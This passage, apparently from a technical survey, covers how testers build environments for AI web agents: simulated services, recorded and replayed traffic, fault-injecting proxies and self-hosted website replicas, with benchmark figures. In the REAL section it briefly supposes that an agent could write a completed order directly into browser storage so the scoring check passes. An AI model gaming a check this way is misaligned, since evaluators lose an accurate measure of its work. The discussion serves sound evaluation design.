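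A more thorough remedy is to keep an explicit record of the state, such as a list of the order, its price, the return and the reason. *Gecko* (2026) gives the simulator such a record with every call and instructs it not to contradict the record or any earlier successful reply. This helps only if the record is correct after each write.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can update such a record. Seven recent models were given the complete state and the tool's code for 400 calls from 167 simulated services, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. They almost always got the state right when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something they got it completely right in only 10% to 23% of cases. With five changes, no model exceeded 4%. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states after three or more changes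 came with a fully correct reply. In those cases, the agent has no sign of the error until a later read exposes it.

This is a strict test, since one wrong field makes the whole state wrong, and some fields can't be predicted, such as timestamps that the code takes from the clock. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Still, they were given the actual code, and a model that imitates a shop from its documentation has less information. When a tester has code for the writes, it makes more sense to run that code and use the language model only to word the replies.

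Consistency checks can catch some of the remaining errors. A program can compare the return number and price in each reply with the record and have the model write a new reply if they differ. For *SynthTools* (2025), people inspected a modest number of simulated replies and a second language model judged thousands. Neither kind of check catches an error in the record if the reply agrees with it.

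A tester can't branch a model-written service exactly, even if its replies are consistent. The tester can copy the history and the state record at step 12, but the model still samples a new reply for every new call. At best, the results are statistically repeatable, and only while the model stays the same. Guo and colleagues named upgrades to GPT-4 as a weakness of their first simulator for this reason.

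### What mocks leave out

A mock that accepts requests the real service would reject hides failures. It can also create false failures by rejecting valid requests. Mocks often accept too much because they omit permission rules. Wang and colleagues left login out of their fake services and assumed it had already happened. An agent with an expired session, or one trying to return another customer's order, might succeed there but fail at the real shop.

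Gecko's instructions are even more lenient. If the agent looks up something missing from the state record, the model must invent realistic data instead of reporting that nothing was found. An agent that mistypes an order number may therefore receive a made-up order and carry on. The model also must not add any restriction that isn't in the documentation or the record. If the real shop requires a photo for a "defective" return but doesn't mention this anywhere, the mock will accept the return without one. MirrorAPI has a similar gap, because its developers removed replies from the training data if they departed from the documentation.

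Mocks also tend to answer promptly, whereas a real courier service may take forty seconds to confirm a booking, and an impatient agent may give up and book a second collection. MirrorAPI doesn't imitate connection failures either, which can hide the advantage of an agent that recovers from them. This seems to have happened in a comparison of depth-first search with a single attempt. Depth-first search had a smaller advantage than MirrorAPI's developers expected, and they attributed this to having fewer failed calls to recover from.

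In a partial failure, the service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Pakhomov and colleagues simulated this in AppWorld by leaving a completed change in the database and replacing the success message with an error. Success on the whole task fell from 49% to 38%. In the 40 tasks where the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% after the true message. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, a difference that may be due to chance. Unlike a real timeout, the false message included a statement that no data had changed, so these rates may not carry over to real outages. Still, a mock that always confirms writes would not have revealed the problem. Testers can build partial failures into a fake, or inject them through a proxy between the agent and the service.

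*LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that frequent interface changes have often made the tools in benchmarks with real APIs unusable. A mock stays at the version its builder copied, so it can wrongly pass or fail an agent after the real API changes. If the shop has since renamed the field for the return reason, an agent that uses the old name passes the test but fails in practice, while one that uses the correct new name fails the test.

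False failures are a particular risk in branches, because a branch is meant to leave the recorded path. In *Trace2World* (2026), which rebuilds apps from recorded use, buttons without a programmed function remain visible but do nothing, so an agent that sensibly clicks one may appear to be stuck. Firefly's errors have a similar effect on an agent that takes a valid route nobody recorded. In Firefly's failed runs, 66.8% of calls deviated strongly from the reference solution. Some of those agents presumably made mistakes, but others may have failed because the simulator had no response for their calls.

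The tester needs to know when a run exceeds what the mock can do. Wang and colleagues score each run as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error. If one branch of a product-return test requires an exchange and the fake shop has no function for it, the failure is an environment error and shouldn't count against the agent. An overly lenient mock is harder to notice because the run succeeds.

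## Recorded network traffic

A tester can avoid invented replies by storing what the real shop and courier sent and replaying it later. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for web agents. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and showed how to answer them on real websites, while the researchers stored the traffic between browser and site. Agents could then practise on an offline approximation of each site. The method reproduces real pages without anyone having to program them, but only if the recording contains what those pages request.

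### Recording and replaying a request

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP requests. Each request has a method (usually GET to fetch data or POST to send it), an address, and headers with details such as cookies and the preferred language. It may also have a body, such as the contents of a form. The site responds with a status code, its own headers and usually a body. One page of the shop may need dozens of requests for its text, images, prices and code.

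Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the recorder has to read it before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. One place to do this is inside the browser. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from a program, passes each request to the tester's code, which can answer, change or abort it. This method captures only that browser's traffic, so if the agent gets the courier's price from the command line, the recording won't include it.

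A tester can record the agent's network traffic with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's machine and the internet. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes how a proxy reads encrypted traffic. The proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the agent's browser and another to the website. It presents the browser with its own certificate instead of the website's. The browser would normally reject this certificate, so the tester first sets the agent's machine to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt each message, store or change it, and encrypt it again. The tester also has to send every program's traffic through the proxy, which may require a separate setting for each program. Some phone apps accept only their maker's certificate and won't connect through the proxy.

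The recorder stores each response under a key built from the request's method, address and often parts of its headers and body. During replay, the browser loads the page as usual, but the replayer intercepts each request, computes its key and returns the stored response.

The browser also runs the page's code again, so a replayed page still reacts to clicks. For example, a date picker that runs entirely in the browser may let the agent choose a date that nobody chose during the recording. The recording limits the agent only when an action needs a server response that was not recorded.

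If the replayer finds no response for a key, it has a cache miss and can handle it in three ways:

- It can return an error. This keeps the test isolated, but the agent may see a broken page.
- It can return the response to a similar request. The run continues, possibly with wrong information.
- It can send the request to the real site. The agent then sees a mixture of the recorded shop and today's shop, and a form that it submits may file a real return.

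### File formats and matching rules

Testers usually store the traffic in one of two formats. HAR (HTTP Archive) is a structured text file that browsers and testing tools can write. WARC (Web ARChive) is the format used by web archives such as the Internet Archive. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues explain in *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) that both hold largely the same information, namely the headers and bodies of all requests and responses, with details such as the time of each. Unlike HAR, WARC removes duplicates.

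Neither format determines how a replayer matches requests. When Playwright replays a HAR file, it requires the same address and method, and the same body for POST requests. If several recordings qualify, it chooses the one with the most matching headers. If the recorded response is a redirect, Playwright follows it. Docs.rs' *ferridriver 0.4.0* describes a tool modelled on Playwright's replay that takes the first recording with the same method and address. With that rule, a form submitted with "defective" could receive the response recorded for "changed my mind", whereas Playwright would report a miss for the same file.

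Playwright can't serve a request from a HAR file if a service worker handles it. A service worker is a script that a website installs to handle the page's requests in the background. RubyDoc.info's *Playwright::BrowserContext#route_from_har* recommends blocking service workers during replay.

Testers can also edit a recording by hand. Playwright's documentation shows how to add an item to a list by changing the stored response. A tester could likewise change the courier's price from €6.90 to €20 and see whether the agent still books the collection, provided the agent requests the price after the branch point.

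### A timestamp that breaks the match

Suppose the tester has recorded the agent submitting the return form with "changed my mind". A script on the shop's page adds the current time to the address and a random request ID to the body:

```
POST /returns?time=23:41:07
order=5512  reason=changed_mind  request=k83f
```

When the agent repeats the same form submission during replay, the script sends a different time and ID. A key made from the full address and body then no longer matches, so the replayer reports a miss.

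The tester can repair this by normalising the key, which means leaving out the parts that change between visits without affecting the answer. Here these are the time and the request ID. The order number and the reason have to stay in the key. If the tester takes the easy route and leaves out the whole body, both reasons produce the same key:

| Key made from | Agent chooses "changed my mind" | Agent chooses "defective" |
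|---|---|---|
| Full address and full body | Miss, although the answer exists | Miss |
| Address without time, body without request ID | Recorded confirmation with fee | Miss |
| Address without time, no body | Recorded confirmation with fee | The same confirmation with fee, which may be wrong |

The miss in the second row is correct, because nobody recorded what happens after "defective". In the third row, the run continues without any sign of a problem. The branch was meant to test whether the shop also charges the fee for defective goods, and the tester may conclude from this run that it does.

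A user of the proxy mitmproxy reports both problems in the forum post *Server replay with POST*. No requests matched when the key included the request body, but when mitmproxy ignored the body, every POST request to the same address received the first recorded response.

Some values change in every run but must stay the same across related requests within a run. HackerNoon's *Harmageddon is cancelled* gives the example of a request ID that appears in one call and again in the body of a later one. The recorded response may also contain the old ID, and a page that checks it may reject the response even though the key matched. In that case, the replayer has to write the new ID into the response before returning it.

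Session tokens cause less trouble when the tester replays a single recording, because the recorded page already contains the token that the browser will send back. When the tester combines recordings, different tokens prevent the browser's requests from matching the recorded ones. For example, the tester might file a second return on another day to add the missing "defective" response. That request would contain a different token and order number, and the tester would have to map both to the ones in the prefix.

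### Automatic rules in Weblica-Cache

Writing such rules by hand for thousands of websites is impractical. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) automates the work to build Weblica-Cache, a collection of recorded websites for training agents. An agent based on the open model Qwen3-VL-32B first performs a task while the system records all traffic. The system then plays the session back and collects the misses. It compares each missed request with similar ones in the recording to find which parameters changed, and creates rules for that website from the results.

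The rules remove changing values from addresses, headers and bodies. If a request still doesn't match, the replayer tries progressively looser keys. This matches more requests, but each looser key also increases the risk of returning the wrong response, so testers would benefit from logging which level produced each match. For requests that don't affect the page, such as those to analytics services, the system makes up a response.

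Kar and colleagues validate the rules by playing the session back with the network cut off. Otherwise, the replayer may appear to work while fetching missing parts from the live site. They keep a session only if the agent completes its task offline. They took their tasks from a pool covering 146,000 websites and kept 15,600 recorded environments with their tasks.

This filter makes the collection reliable but not representative. It excludes websites that don't work offline and tasks that were too hard for the recording agent. It also guarantees only that the route the recording agent took will work. A different agent may find a shorter route and run into a cache miss. An agent's success rate in Weblica-Cache is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on the same websites live.

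This is less of a problem for training, because what agents learn from recordings carries over to live websites to some extent. A small model trained in the cached environments solved 35.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the live benchmark described earlier, up from 28.6% before that training. Training the same way on websites written by a language model raised the score to 39.2%, but the model trained in the cached environments did slightly better on a benchmark of shopping tasks (35.8% against 34.2%). Kar and colleagues still call the recordings a narrow and partial view of a site, and they turned to generated websites partly because tasks that change data are difficult to capture in a cache.

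### The same request before and after a write

The agent looks up the order with the same request before and after it files the return, but the two lookups should get different answers. Recorded traffic therefore has the same problem as the stubs and cached replies in the previous section. Replaying the recorded answers in order works only if the agent repeats the recorded actions exactly.

A better method is to count writes instead of reads. In ray.run's *modifying network requests and saving to har*, a user asks about this problem and suggests adding a unique header to each request. Playwright uses headers to choose between recordings that otherwise match equally well, so a header containing the number of writes so far could select the right one. The tester would set this header to "0" on every request before the agent files the return and "1" on every request afterward, both when recording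 and when replaying.

With several branches, the number of writes isn't enough, because "changed my mind" and "defective" each count as one write but lead to different orders. The key would have to identify the writes themselves, which causes the extra misses mentioned for cached tool replies. These would include misses for the courier's price list, even though it doesn't depend on the return.

To avoid this, the tester has to specify which reads depend on which writes. This is easy for a single order, but doing it for a whole shop, with stock levels, refunds, vouchers and emails, would in effect mean programming a fake shop. A stateful fake would be the more natural tool for that.

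As with a stateful fake, the tester has to restore the record of earlier writes together with the agent's machine. If the replayer runs inside that machine, a snapshot of the machine includes the replayer's memory, so restoring the snapshot also restores the record.

### WebSockets and streams

Record and replay relies on each response belonging to a request, but a WebSocket lets both sides send messages at any time over the same connection once the browser has opened it with an ordinary request. Chats, live prices and shared documents often use WebSockets.

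If the customer in the product return chats through a WebSocket, their messages don't have keys of their own, so the replayer needs another rule for when to send them. It can send "the box is open" forty seconds after the connection opens, as in the recording, or after the agent's second message. Neither rule works if the agent asks a new question, such as whether the grinder was loud from the first day, because the agent might still receive the answer about the box.

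A stream is a single response that arrives in pieces, perhaps over several minutes. A courier's tracking page might use one to report each stage of a delivery. The replayer has to reproduce the pauses as well as the content. If it sends everything at once, an agent that takes a screenshot after two seconds will see that the delivery has already finished.

Hantke and colleagues loaded 8,544 popular websites and recorded 1,455 requests to open a WebSocket, so at most about one site in six opened one. However, they didn't interact with the pages, and many chats connect only after somebody opens the chat window.

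### How closely a replayed page behaves like the original

Even if the recording contains a response to every request, a page can behave differently on replay. Its code may read the clock or draw random numbers, and a newer browser may treat old code differently. Hantke and colleagues give the example of a secure page from 2010 that loads a script over an unencrypted connection. Browsers at the time ran the script, but current ones block it, so the replayed page may lack functions it originally had. A tester should therefore keep the browser version with the recording.

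They measured the difference on 8,150 popular websites. While a browser visited each site live, two proxies stored the traffic as HAR and WARC files, and a script on the page counted calls to two groups of browser functions, one for page styling and one for messages between scripts. The researchers then replayed the files and counted the calls again.

With both HAR and WARC, the number of calls to a given function on a given site matched the live visit in only 54% of cases. Averaged over all sites, the replayed pages differed from the live baseline by 13.9% with HAR and 13.3% with WARC. Most of the differences were missing calls. Advertisements, for instance, often stayed at a static logo because their code could no longer contact the advertising company. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls. Some functions ran more often than in the live visit, which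 the researchers attribute to responses arriving without the usual network delay.

The paper's own format, .web, differed from the baseline by only 0.7%, and 93% of the counts were the same. A modified Chromium browser produces it by logging what the page does while it runs, including every request, every change to the page and every call to important browser functions. A researcher later reads this log instead of running the page again.

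The 0.7% comes from comparing two records of the same visit, while the 13% comes from comparing a visit with a second run of the page. Some of that 13% might appear in any second run, however good the recording. The log can't replace a replay for testing agents, because it contains no page on which an agent could click "defective".

It is also unclear how much the 13% matters to an agent. A missing advertisement rarely affects a return form and may even make the page easier to use. But if the shop enables its "submit" button only after a security check with an outside service, the agent can't complete the task when that exchange is missing.

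### Short tasks on archived pages

*WARC-BENCH* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings to test agents on short tasks. A person can complete each of its 438 tasks, such as selecting a date, moving a slider or formatting a comment, in at most 20 actions. Every run starts from a fresh copy of an archived page, and for most tasks a program checks the result, for example whether the slider has the right value.

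The method works well for short tasks, because much of what they require happens inside the browser. A longer task, such as returning the grinder, needs new pages from the server at many points, and the recording must contain each one.

Srivastava and colleagues report that the agent sees an error in their environments if an interaction needs something that the recording doesn't contain. They often couldn't archive websites that use Cloudflare or block bots. URLs with timestamps, random numbers or session IDs needed special treatment during replay.

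The 200 tasks in the test set all use real websites. Of the 238 development tasks, 60 use real websites and 178 use websites written by a language model, all recorded in the same way. Most models did worse on the real websites. GPT-5 solved 61.7% of the real development tasks and 72.7% of the synthetic ones, and OpenAI's computer-use model solved 49.4% and 62.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the study, solved 81.7% and 84.3%, a difference within chance for 60 real tasks. GPT-4o did better on the real tasks, though it solved few of either kind.

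These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. The gap suggests that generated pages are easier than real ones, but the tasks also differed. On real websites, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 81.7% of the development tasks but only 64.8% of the test tasks, so the choice of tasks can affect scores more than whether the website is real.

### The Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine already holds recordings of a vast number of websites. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) considered using it for a benchmark of how agents cope with old and new website designs, but decided against it.

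Their main reason was that the archive contains a finite set of recorded states. An agent that follows an unarchived link or otherwise reaches an unrecorded state gets an error. A search, for example, works only if the archive has a saved results page for the agent's exact words. The Wayback Machine also limits the number of requests, which rules out large tests with many agents in parallel unless the Internet Archive gives permission.

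The archive's coverage is incomplete even for famous websites. When Ishmam and Marino wanted to reconstruct Wikipedia as it looked in 2001, they found no article pages from that time and had to infer the design of those pages from the main page. Testers can't fill such gaps afterwards, but if they make their own recording, they can at least visit the pages that the task is likely to need. The archive also can't process writes. It may hold a copy of the shop's return form, but it has no server to accept a submission.

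### How coverage shrinks along a branch

A branch can use a recording only as long as every request that matters has an answer. As an illustration, suppose that each step of a branch stays within the recording with probability c, independently of the other steps. The probability that the branch gets through k steps without a miss is then

P(k) = cᵏ

If 95% of steps are covered (c = 0.95), about 36% of branches reach the twentieth step (k = 20), since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If 99% are covered, about 82% reach it.

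Even 95% per step is hard to achieve. If a page needs all fifty of its requests to succeed, each one has to succeed 99.9% of the time for the page to load correctly 95% of the time, again assuming independence. It therefore helps to make up responses for analytics and other requests that the page can do without.

Starting from a snapshot makes a run more likely to succeed because it doesn't have to repeat the earlier steps. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a branch that starts after step 12 and ends at step 20 has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 chance of getting through all eight steps.

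Real steps aren't independent, and c isn't constant. The first step of a branch is often the least likely to be in the recording, because the tester chose it to differ from what happened before. If the recording contains only "changed my mind", the probability for "defective" is zero. But a branch may return to the recorded route. An agent that opens an unusual help page and then goes back to the form may need nothing outside the recording afterwards.

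Misses also distort the results of the remaining branches. Suppose the tester starts fifty branches of twenty steps, and 18 finish without a miss, about as many as the formula predicts. If 12 of these succeed, their success rate is 67%. But these are the branches in which the agent behaved most like it did in the recorded run. On the real site, the true rate would be 24% (12 out of 50) if the other 32 all failed, and 88% (44 out of 50) if they all succeeded. The recording can't narrow this range, and counting every miss as a failure gives only its lower end.

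The bias is worse in a comparison. If the tester recorded three runs with "changed my mind" and one with "defective", the second option will have more misses and may look like the worse choice for that reason alone. The tester can record the same number of runs for each option and report each option's misses separately. However, each new recording that includes a write requires another real return, so the live service limits how many routes the tester can record.

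### Injecting faults through a proxy

A proxy can also return faulty responses, which WAREX uses to test whether agents recover from common problems on the web. It can delay a page, show a connection error, replace the page with a server error, withhold its scripts or add a pop-up. The tester chooses the type of fault and when it occurs, for example on the first visit to a certain address, on every third visit or at random. The tester doesn't have to change the agent's code or the website's.

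Kara and colleagues used the proxy with three existing benchmarks: WebVoyager, which uses live websites, and WebArena and REAL, which use imitations of websites. They ran GPT-4o agents without the proxy, then through the proxy without faults, and then with network errors, server errors or delayed scripts. The proxy run without faults shows whether the proxy itself affects the agent. Success rates dropped significantly once faults occurred. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may recover better, but the method works with any agent whose traffic passes through the proxy.

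Kara and colleagues expected a good agent to refresh the page after an error, as a person would, and also tested instructions telling the agent to do so. Refreshing is sensible when the agent is only reading, but after a write it can lead to duplicates like those Pakhomov and colleagues found when they replaced success messages with errors.

A tester can make the same comparison on a recorded or imitated shop by branching from step 12 and having the proxy replace the confirmation in half of the branches. The proxy should introduce this fault at a fixed point, such as the first submission of the form. Random timing would add a second difference between the branches, unless the tester also fixes the seed of the proxy's random number generator.

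## Self-hosted copies of websites

A replica is a working copy or imitation of a website, usually hosted on the tester's own machines. Its code decides what each choice in a form leads to, so a replica of the shop can show what follows "defective", while a recording can show this only if someone chose that option during recording. A replica is close to the stateful fakes described earlier, but the agent uses it through a browser, so it also needs menus, search results, help pages and everything else a customer might open.

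### Inside WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues described a set of replica websites in *WebArena* (2023), and much later work builds on it. They chose four kinds of website after looking through about 200 examples from their own browser histories: an online shop, the pages a shop's owner uses to manage it, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, and GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. The agent can also open a map, a calculator, a notepad, an English Wikipedia and several user manuals.

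These sites run on open-source software that real websites also use, and they contain samples of data from their real counterparts. The GitLab copy, for instance, has popular projects with many open issues alongside small personal ones. The software has many functions that no task requires, which helps with branches because an agent that does something unexpected in the shop will often find that it works. A fake site written for a few tasks may have no function for it.

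A saved cookie logs the agent in before each task. In the shop, the agent uses the account of a customer with more than 35 orders over two years. On the management pages, it uses an owner's account with permission to change everything.

Annotators made the benchmark's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. About 6% of the tasks involve more than one site. A program scores the outcome, for example by checking that a new code repository exists and that its README file lists the right films. The agent's route doesn't affect the score, so the same check works for every branch of a run. At launch in 2023, the best agent, which used GPT-4, solved 10.59% of the tasks, but this figure doesn't describe current models.

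### Resets and shared sites

Each WebArena site runs in a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. A container starts from a read-only image and writes its changes to a separate layer. If the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image, every order, comment and changed setting stored in the old one disappears. WebArena includes scripts that return the sites to a fixed initial state.

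Such a reset returns the shop to its state before step 1, not to step 12. It also leaves the agent's browser unchanged, so the tester has to reset the browser separately. Otherwise it may send a cookie for a login session that no longer exists.

If a script regenerates a site's data on reset instead of restoring a saved copy, the data can change unnoticed. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had people check the programs that score tasks on their replicas, and the programs were right for only 76% of the tasks. The most common cause of error was a reset that hadn't kept the random seed, so the new data no longer matched the expected answers. Rerunning the programs that compute those answers reveals and fixes such errors, and storing the filled database avoids them.

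Runs that share a site can corrupt each other's results. In WebArena's shop, every agent acts for the same customer. In one task, the agent must find out when this customer last bought shampoo, and the correct answer changes if an agent in another run orders some. Shops also tend to keep a logged-in customer's basket on the server, so one agent may pay for goods that another put there. If the tester resets the shop when one run ends, any unfinished run loses its work, and its log will look as if the agent had failed.

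Separate customer accounts prevent some of these collisions, but all runs still share stock levels, forum rankings and the owner's settings. The safe solution is to give each run its own copy of the site, but this can take a lot of computing resources. Ishmam and Marino give the size of WebArena's Wikipedia as 89 GB, and ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation of a revised edition, gives more than 100 GB for GitLab. Containers on one machine can share a read-only image, so extra copies don't multiply the storage needed, but each copy needs its own memory and time to start. Even a slimmed-down GitLab for demonstrations takes two to three minutes to start. Testers can reduce the load by sharing the sites that no agent changes, such as the encyclopedia, and copying only the others.

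*WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, runs each task in isolation, so testers can run many at once. Some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps, solved 37.0%. Isolation prevents runs from affecting each other, but it doesn't by itself provide a copy of a site as it was partway through a run, such as at step 12.

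### Rescoring a finished run

The program that scores a run can also be wrong. *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 revision of the benchmark, audited all 812 tasks. It kept the original containers, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match the task. The original scoring often looked for a certain piece of text in the answer. The new version compares values by type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, and it checks the server's state for tasks that change something. With one baseline agent, these changes reduced the number of successes wrongly scored as failures by about 11%.

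Some of the changes make the test stricter. In the original version, an agent asked to report a figure could pass just by opening the page that contained it. The new version requires a structured answer that names the kind of task, the outcome and the data. The size of the smaller "Hard" set varies by version, with 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in the documentation, so a score on it means little without the version number.

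The new scoring program needs only the agent's structured answer and a HAR file of the run's network traffic, so the tester can correct an error in a check and rescore old runs without starting any websites. Changing the scoring rules can change the results substantially. In *WebAnything*, a paper on building replicas automatically, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored the same 325 information tasks twice. Their small model passed 39 under the strict rules and 105 when they ignored mistakes in the answer's format.

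A tester can rescore a trace later, for example to count "changed my mind" as a failure. But the trace records only what happened, so it doesn't show how the replica would have responded to "defective". To find out, the tester has to branch from the state the replica was in before the form was sent.

### State in the browser

Where a site keeps that state largely determines how hard it is to restore. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) keeps it in the browser. The benchmark has 112 tasks on imitations of 11 well-known websites, such as Omnizon for Amazon, GoMail for Gmail and Staynb for Airbnb. The server only delivers the site's code and starting data, which are the same for every visitor. The agent's changes go into local storage, a small store that the browser keeps for each website. Prices, stock and dates are fixed, so nothing changes by itself.

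In the notation of the first section, the server's state wₜ is now constant, and the orders and messages belong to lₜ, which a snapshot saves. Restoring the agent's browser to its state at step 12 therefore restores the shop too. Branches in separate browsers can't interfere with each other, and opening "/clear" resets a site. For tasks that change a site's data, a program scores the run by comparing local storage before and after. The tester can also branch by copying only local storage, which takes very little space, but this would lose a half-completed form, which usually exists only in the browser's memory.

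This arrangement suits tasks with one person on one website. The browser keeps a separate store for each web address, so an order at Omnizon can't by itself produce a confirmation in GoMail. A customer who opened the shop on their own computer wouldn't see a return the agent had filed. The agent also has all the shop's data on its own machine, and Garg and colleagues give it unrestricted access to the browser. An agent that can run scripts there could in principle write a finished order straight into local storage, and the scoring program would find the expected change, even though an order written that way would never reach a real shop's server.

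Garg and colleagues host the sites themselves, so testers don't have to install them. But a test can be repeated exactly months later only if the hosted code hasn't changed. The best model at launch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 41.07% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved 14.29%, though both models have long had successors.

### Copying a server in the middle of a run

A shop with a real server keeps its state in several programs. The database contains orders, returns and stock. A session store records who is logged in and which form tokens are still valid. A queue holds jobs to run later, such as sending a confirmation email or starting a refund. A search index holds a copy of some of the data, arranged for fast searching. There may also be caches and uploaded files, such as a photo of the grinder.

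To branch at step 12, the tester has to copy all of these from the same moment. If the copy includes only the database, the agent's cookie refers to a session that doesn't exist, and the next click leads to the login page. If the queue is newer than the database, the shop may try to refund a return that nobody has filed. If the search index is newer, a search may list the order as returned while the order's own page shows no return. An agent that notices the contradiction may spend several steps investigating it, and the tester may mistake this for a weakness in the agent.

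Xie and colleagues found such a mismatch when they restarted a replica of Apple's shop from WebHarbor, the collection of local website mirrors that people build with the help of programming agents. After the restart, the shopping bag still contained its goods, but the login session was no longer valid.

To make a consistent copy, a tester can wait for the agent's last request to finish and then pause all of the shop's programs, including those that work through the queue. The tester then copies their storage, starts a second shop from the copy and lets the first continue. The second shop must have the same web address as the first, because the browser's cookies and the links on the open page are tied to that address. Both shops can use the same address if each branch has a private network in which the address leads to that branch's shop. These networks shouldn't be connected to the internet,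 or both shops may send the same queued email to a real person.

It is often simpler to run the whole shop in one virtual machine and save that machine, including its memory, together with the agent's machine. The copy then includes everything, even half-finished jobs. The whole-machine snapshots in the first section took under a second to restore, though a site of WebArena's size may need longer. In either case the copy still uses the current time, so a session that was valid at 23:40 may have expired by morning.

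### One record for the whole site

Copying is easier if a site keeps its entire state in one record. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites this way for WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks. When the agent clicks or types, the page passes the action to a program that holds the state and computes the next one by fixed rules. The site then draws the page from the new state. The record includes the current page, the search and filter settings, and the facts about each item that the agent has seen so far.

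Each task comes with its own generated data. If the task is to put a bag under $300 with a certain rating into the basket, the generator creates exactly one bag that fits. It can add others that look the same in the search results and differ only in a detail shown on their own pages, such as the seller. Adding these lets the researchers control how much an agent has to explore. Having exactly one correct bag makes the site less like a real shop, where two bags may fit the request, or none.

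Chung and colleagues use the record to compare two runs of the same task, even if the agents clicked in different places. They find the last state that a successful run and a failed run share, and note what each agent did next. In some failed runs, the agent made a wrong choice at that point, often opening the wrong item. In others, it finished too early or kept searching when it could have finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 85.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 82.7%, while three small models solved between 34% and 37%.

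The last common state is a natural place to branch, but the comparison doesn't prove that the next action caused the failure. The agents may have reached that state by different routes, which would give their models different contexts. The agent in the failed run may also have recovered from that action and failed because of a later mistake. Branching from that state with the failed run's context restored would test whether the action caused the failure. A site with an explicit state record suits this experiment because setting the record also sets the page.

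### Replicas built by language models

Building even one replica by hand takes a lot of work, much of which language models now do. The three systems below differ mainly in how closely they follow a real website.

Whereas Weblica-Cache records websites, Weblica-Synth generates new ones. Kar and colleagues tell Claude Code which skill agents should practise, such as choosing dates, and specify a type of business and a visual style. Claude Code then writes the site, checks it with screenshots and corrects it. Without varied businesses and styles, the sites looked alike. The researchers generated 2,810 websites, each with at least ten tasks. As in REAL, the sites keep their state in local storage, and a reset takes 50 to 150 milliseconds.

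In VeriEnv, a system by Chae and colleagues, a programming agent with GPT-5.2 uses screenshots of a real website to write a new site with its own server code and database. The agent then tries the site out in a browser and fixes the errors it finds. It also writes functions that read the database directly, so a program can check whether an agent has completed a task. Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. People who tested a sample found that about 90% of the site features worked, though search worked in only 81% of cases. In an analysis of failures, 39 of 136 websites didn't work, often because the scripts for starting the server were missing. When more than a hundred sites shared one machine, some tried to use the same network port, a conflict that separate containers would prevent.

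WebAnything copies the original site most closely. A program explores the real site in a browser and saves the layout, the images and what the page looked like before and after each action. It then builds a local version from this evidence. A separate checker, which can't edit the code, compares the local version with the evidence. The program fixes any errors the checker finds, and returns to the real site for more evidence if there isn't enough to judge whether the local version is right.

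The separate checker is there to catch mistakes that a builder's own tests miss. Of 219 reports in which the builder had found no problem, the checker passed 56 and failed 139, and the other 24 were blocked at the source. Xie and colleagues could document a specific defect in only 39 of these cases, and the two checks didn't always cover the same version, so the true rate of missed defects is uncertain. In one clear example, the builder had reported no broken images on 25 pages, but the checker found some on three pages of the same version.

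Xie and colleagues built 244 sites with this system. For the 84 sites with cost figures, the recorded model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, with a median of $1.60. These figures are a lower bound because they omit some calls to GPT-6 Astra and the cost of running the browsers. Only 59 of the 85 sites in the group that the figures come from passed the final check, so the recorded cost per usable site is closer to $4. Across the full collection, they confirmed that every home page responded, but two of these pages were blank, and 131 sites had no further review of their appearance.

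None of these systems can access the real site's server. A builder that explores the grinder shop can copy the return form, but it can discover the shop's fee for opened goods only by finding it stated somewhere or by filing a return. Filing a return is a real write, with all the consequences described for live services. The replica may therefore have a return form that looks perfect but applies an invented rule, and that rule decides the result of the branch.

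### Appearance and behaviour

Xie and colleagues measured appearance and behaviour separately on five websites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor had copied. For appearance, they compared screenshots of 14 pages with older captures of the originals using pixel similarity, which is 1 minus the average difference in colour values, so identical screenshots score 1. Three people also judged the pages without knowing which system had made them. For behaviour, they planned 30 tests, such as searching, submitting a form or changing stored data, and ran them offline.

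| | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| Pages judged closer to the original (2 ties) | 12 | 0 |
| Planned tests that could run | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Planned tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

WebAnything's copies looked more like the original sites, but WebHarbor's passed four more functional tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only one of WebAnything's tests ran and failed. The others it missed couldn't run, for example because the copied site lacked the function being tested. Some captures of Apple's and ESPN's sites were defective, but WebAnything still led on a related measure of visual similarity when the researchers excluded both sites.

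A single score for a copy's appearance and behaviour would hide which of the two is accurate. A screenshot of a shop's return form has a pixel similarity of 1 but does nothing when the agent clicks on it, while a plain form in the wrong colours can apply the shop's rules correctly. Appearance and layout matter most for testing whether an agent finds the field for the return reason, and the rules matter most for testing what happens after it gives "defective" as the reason.

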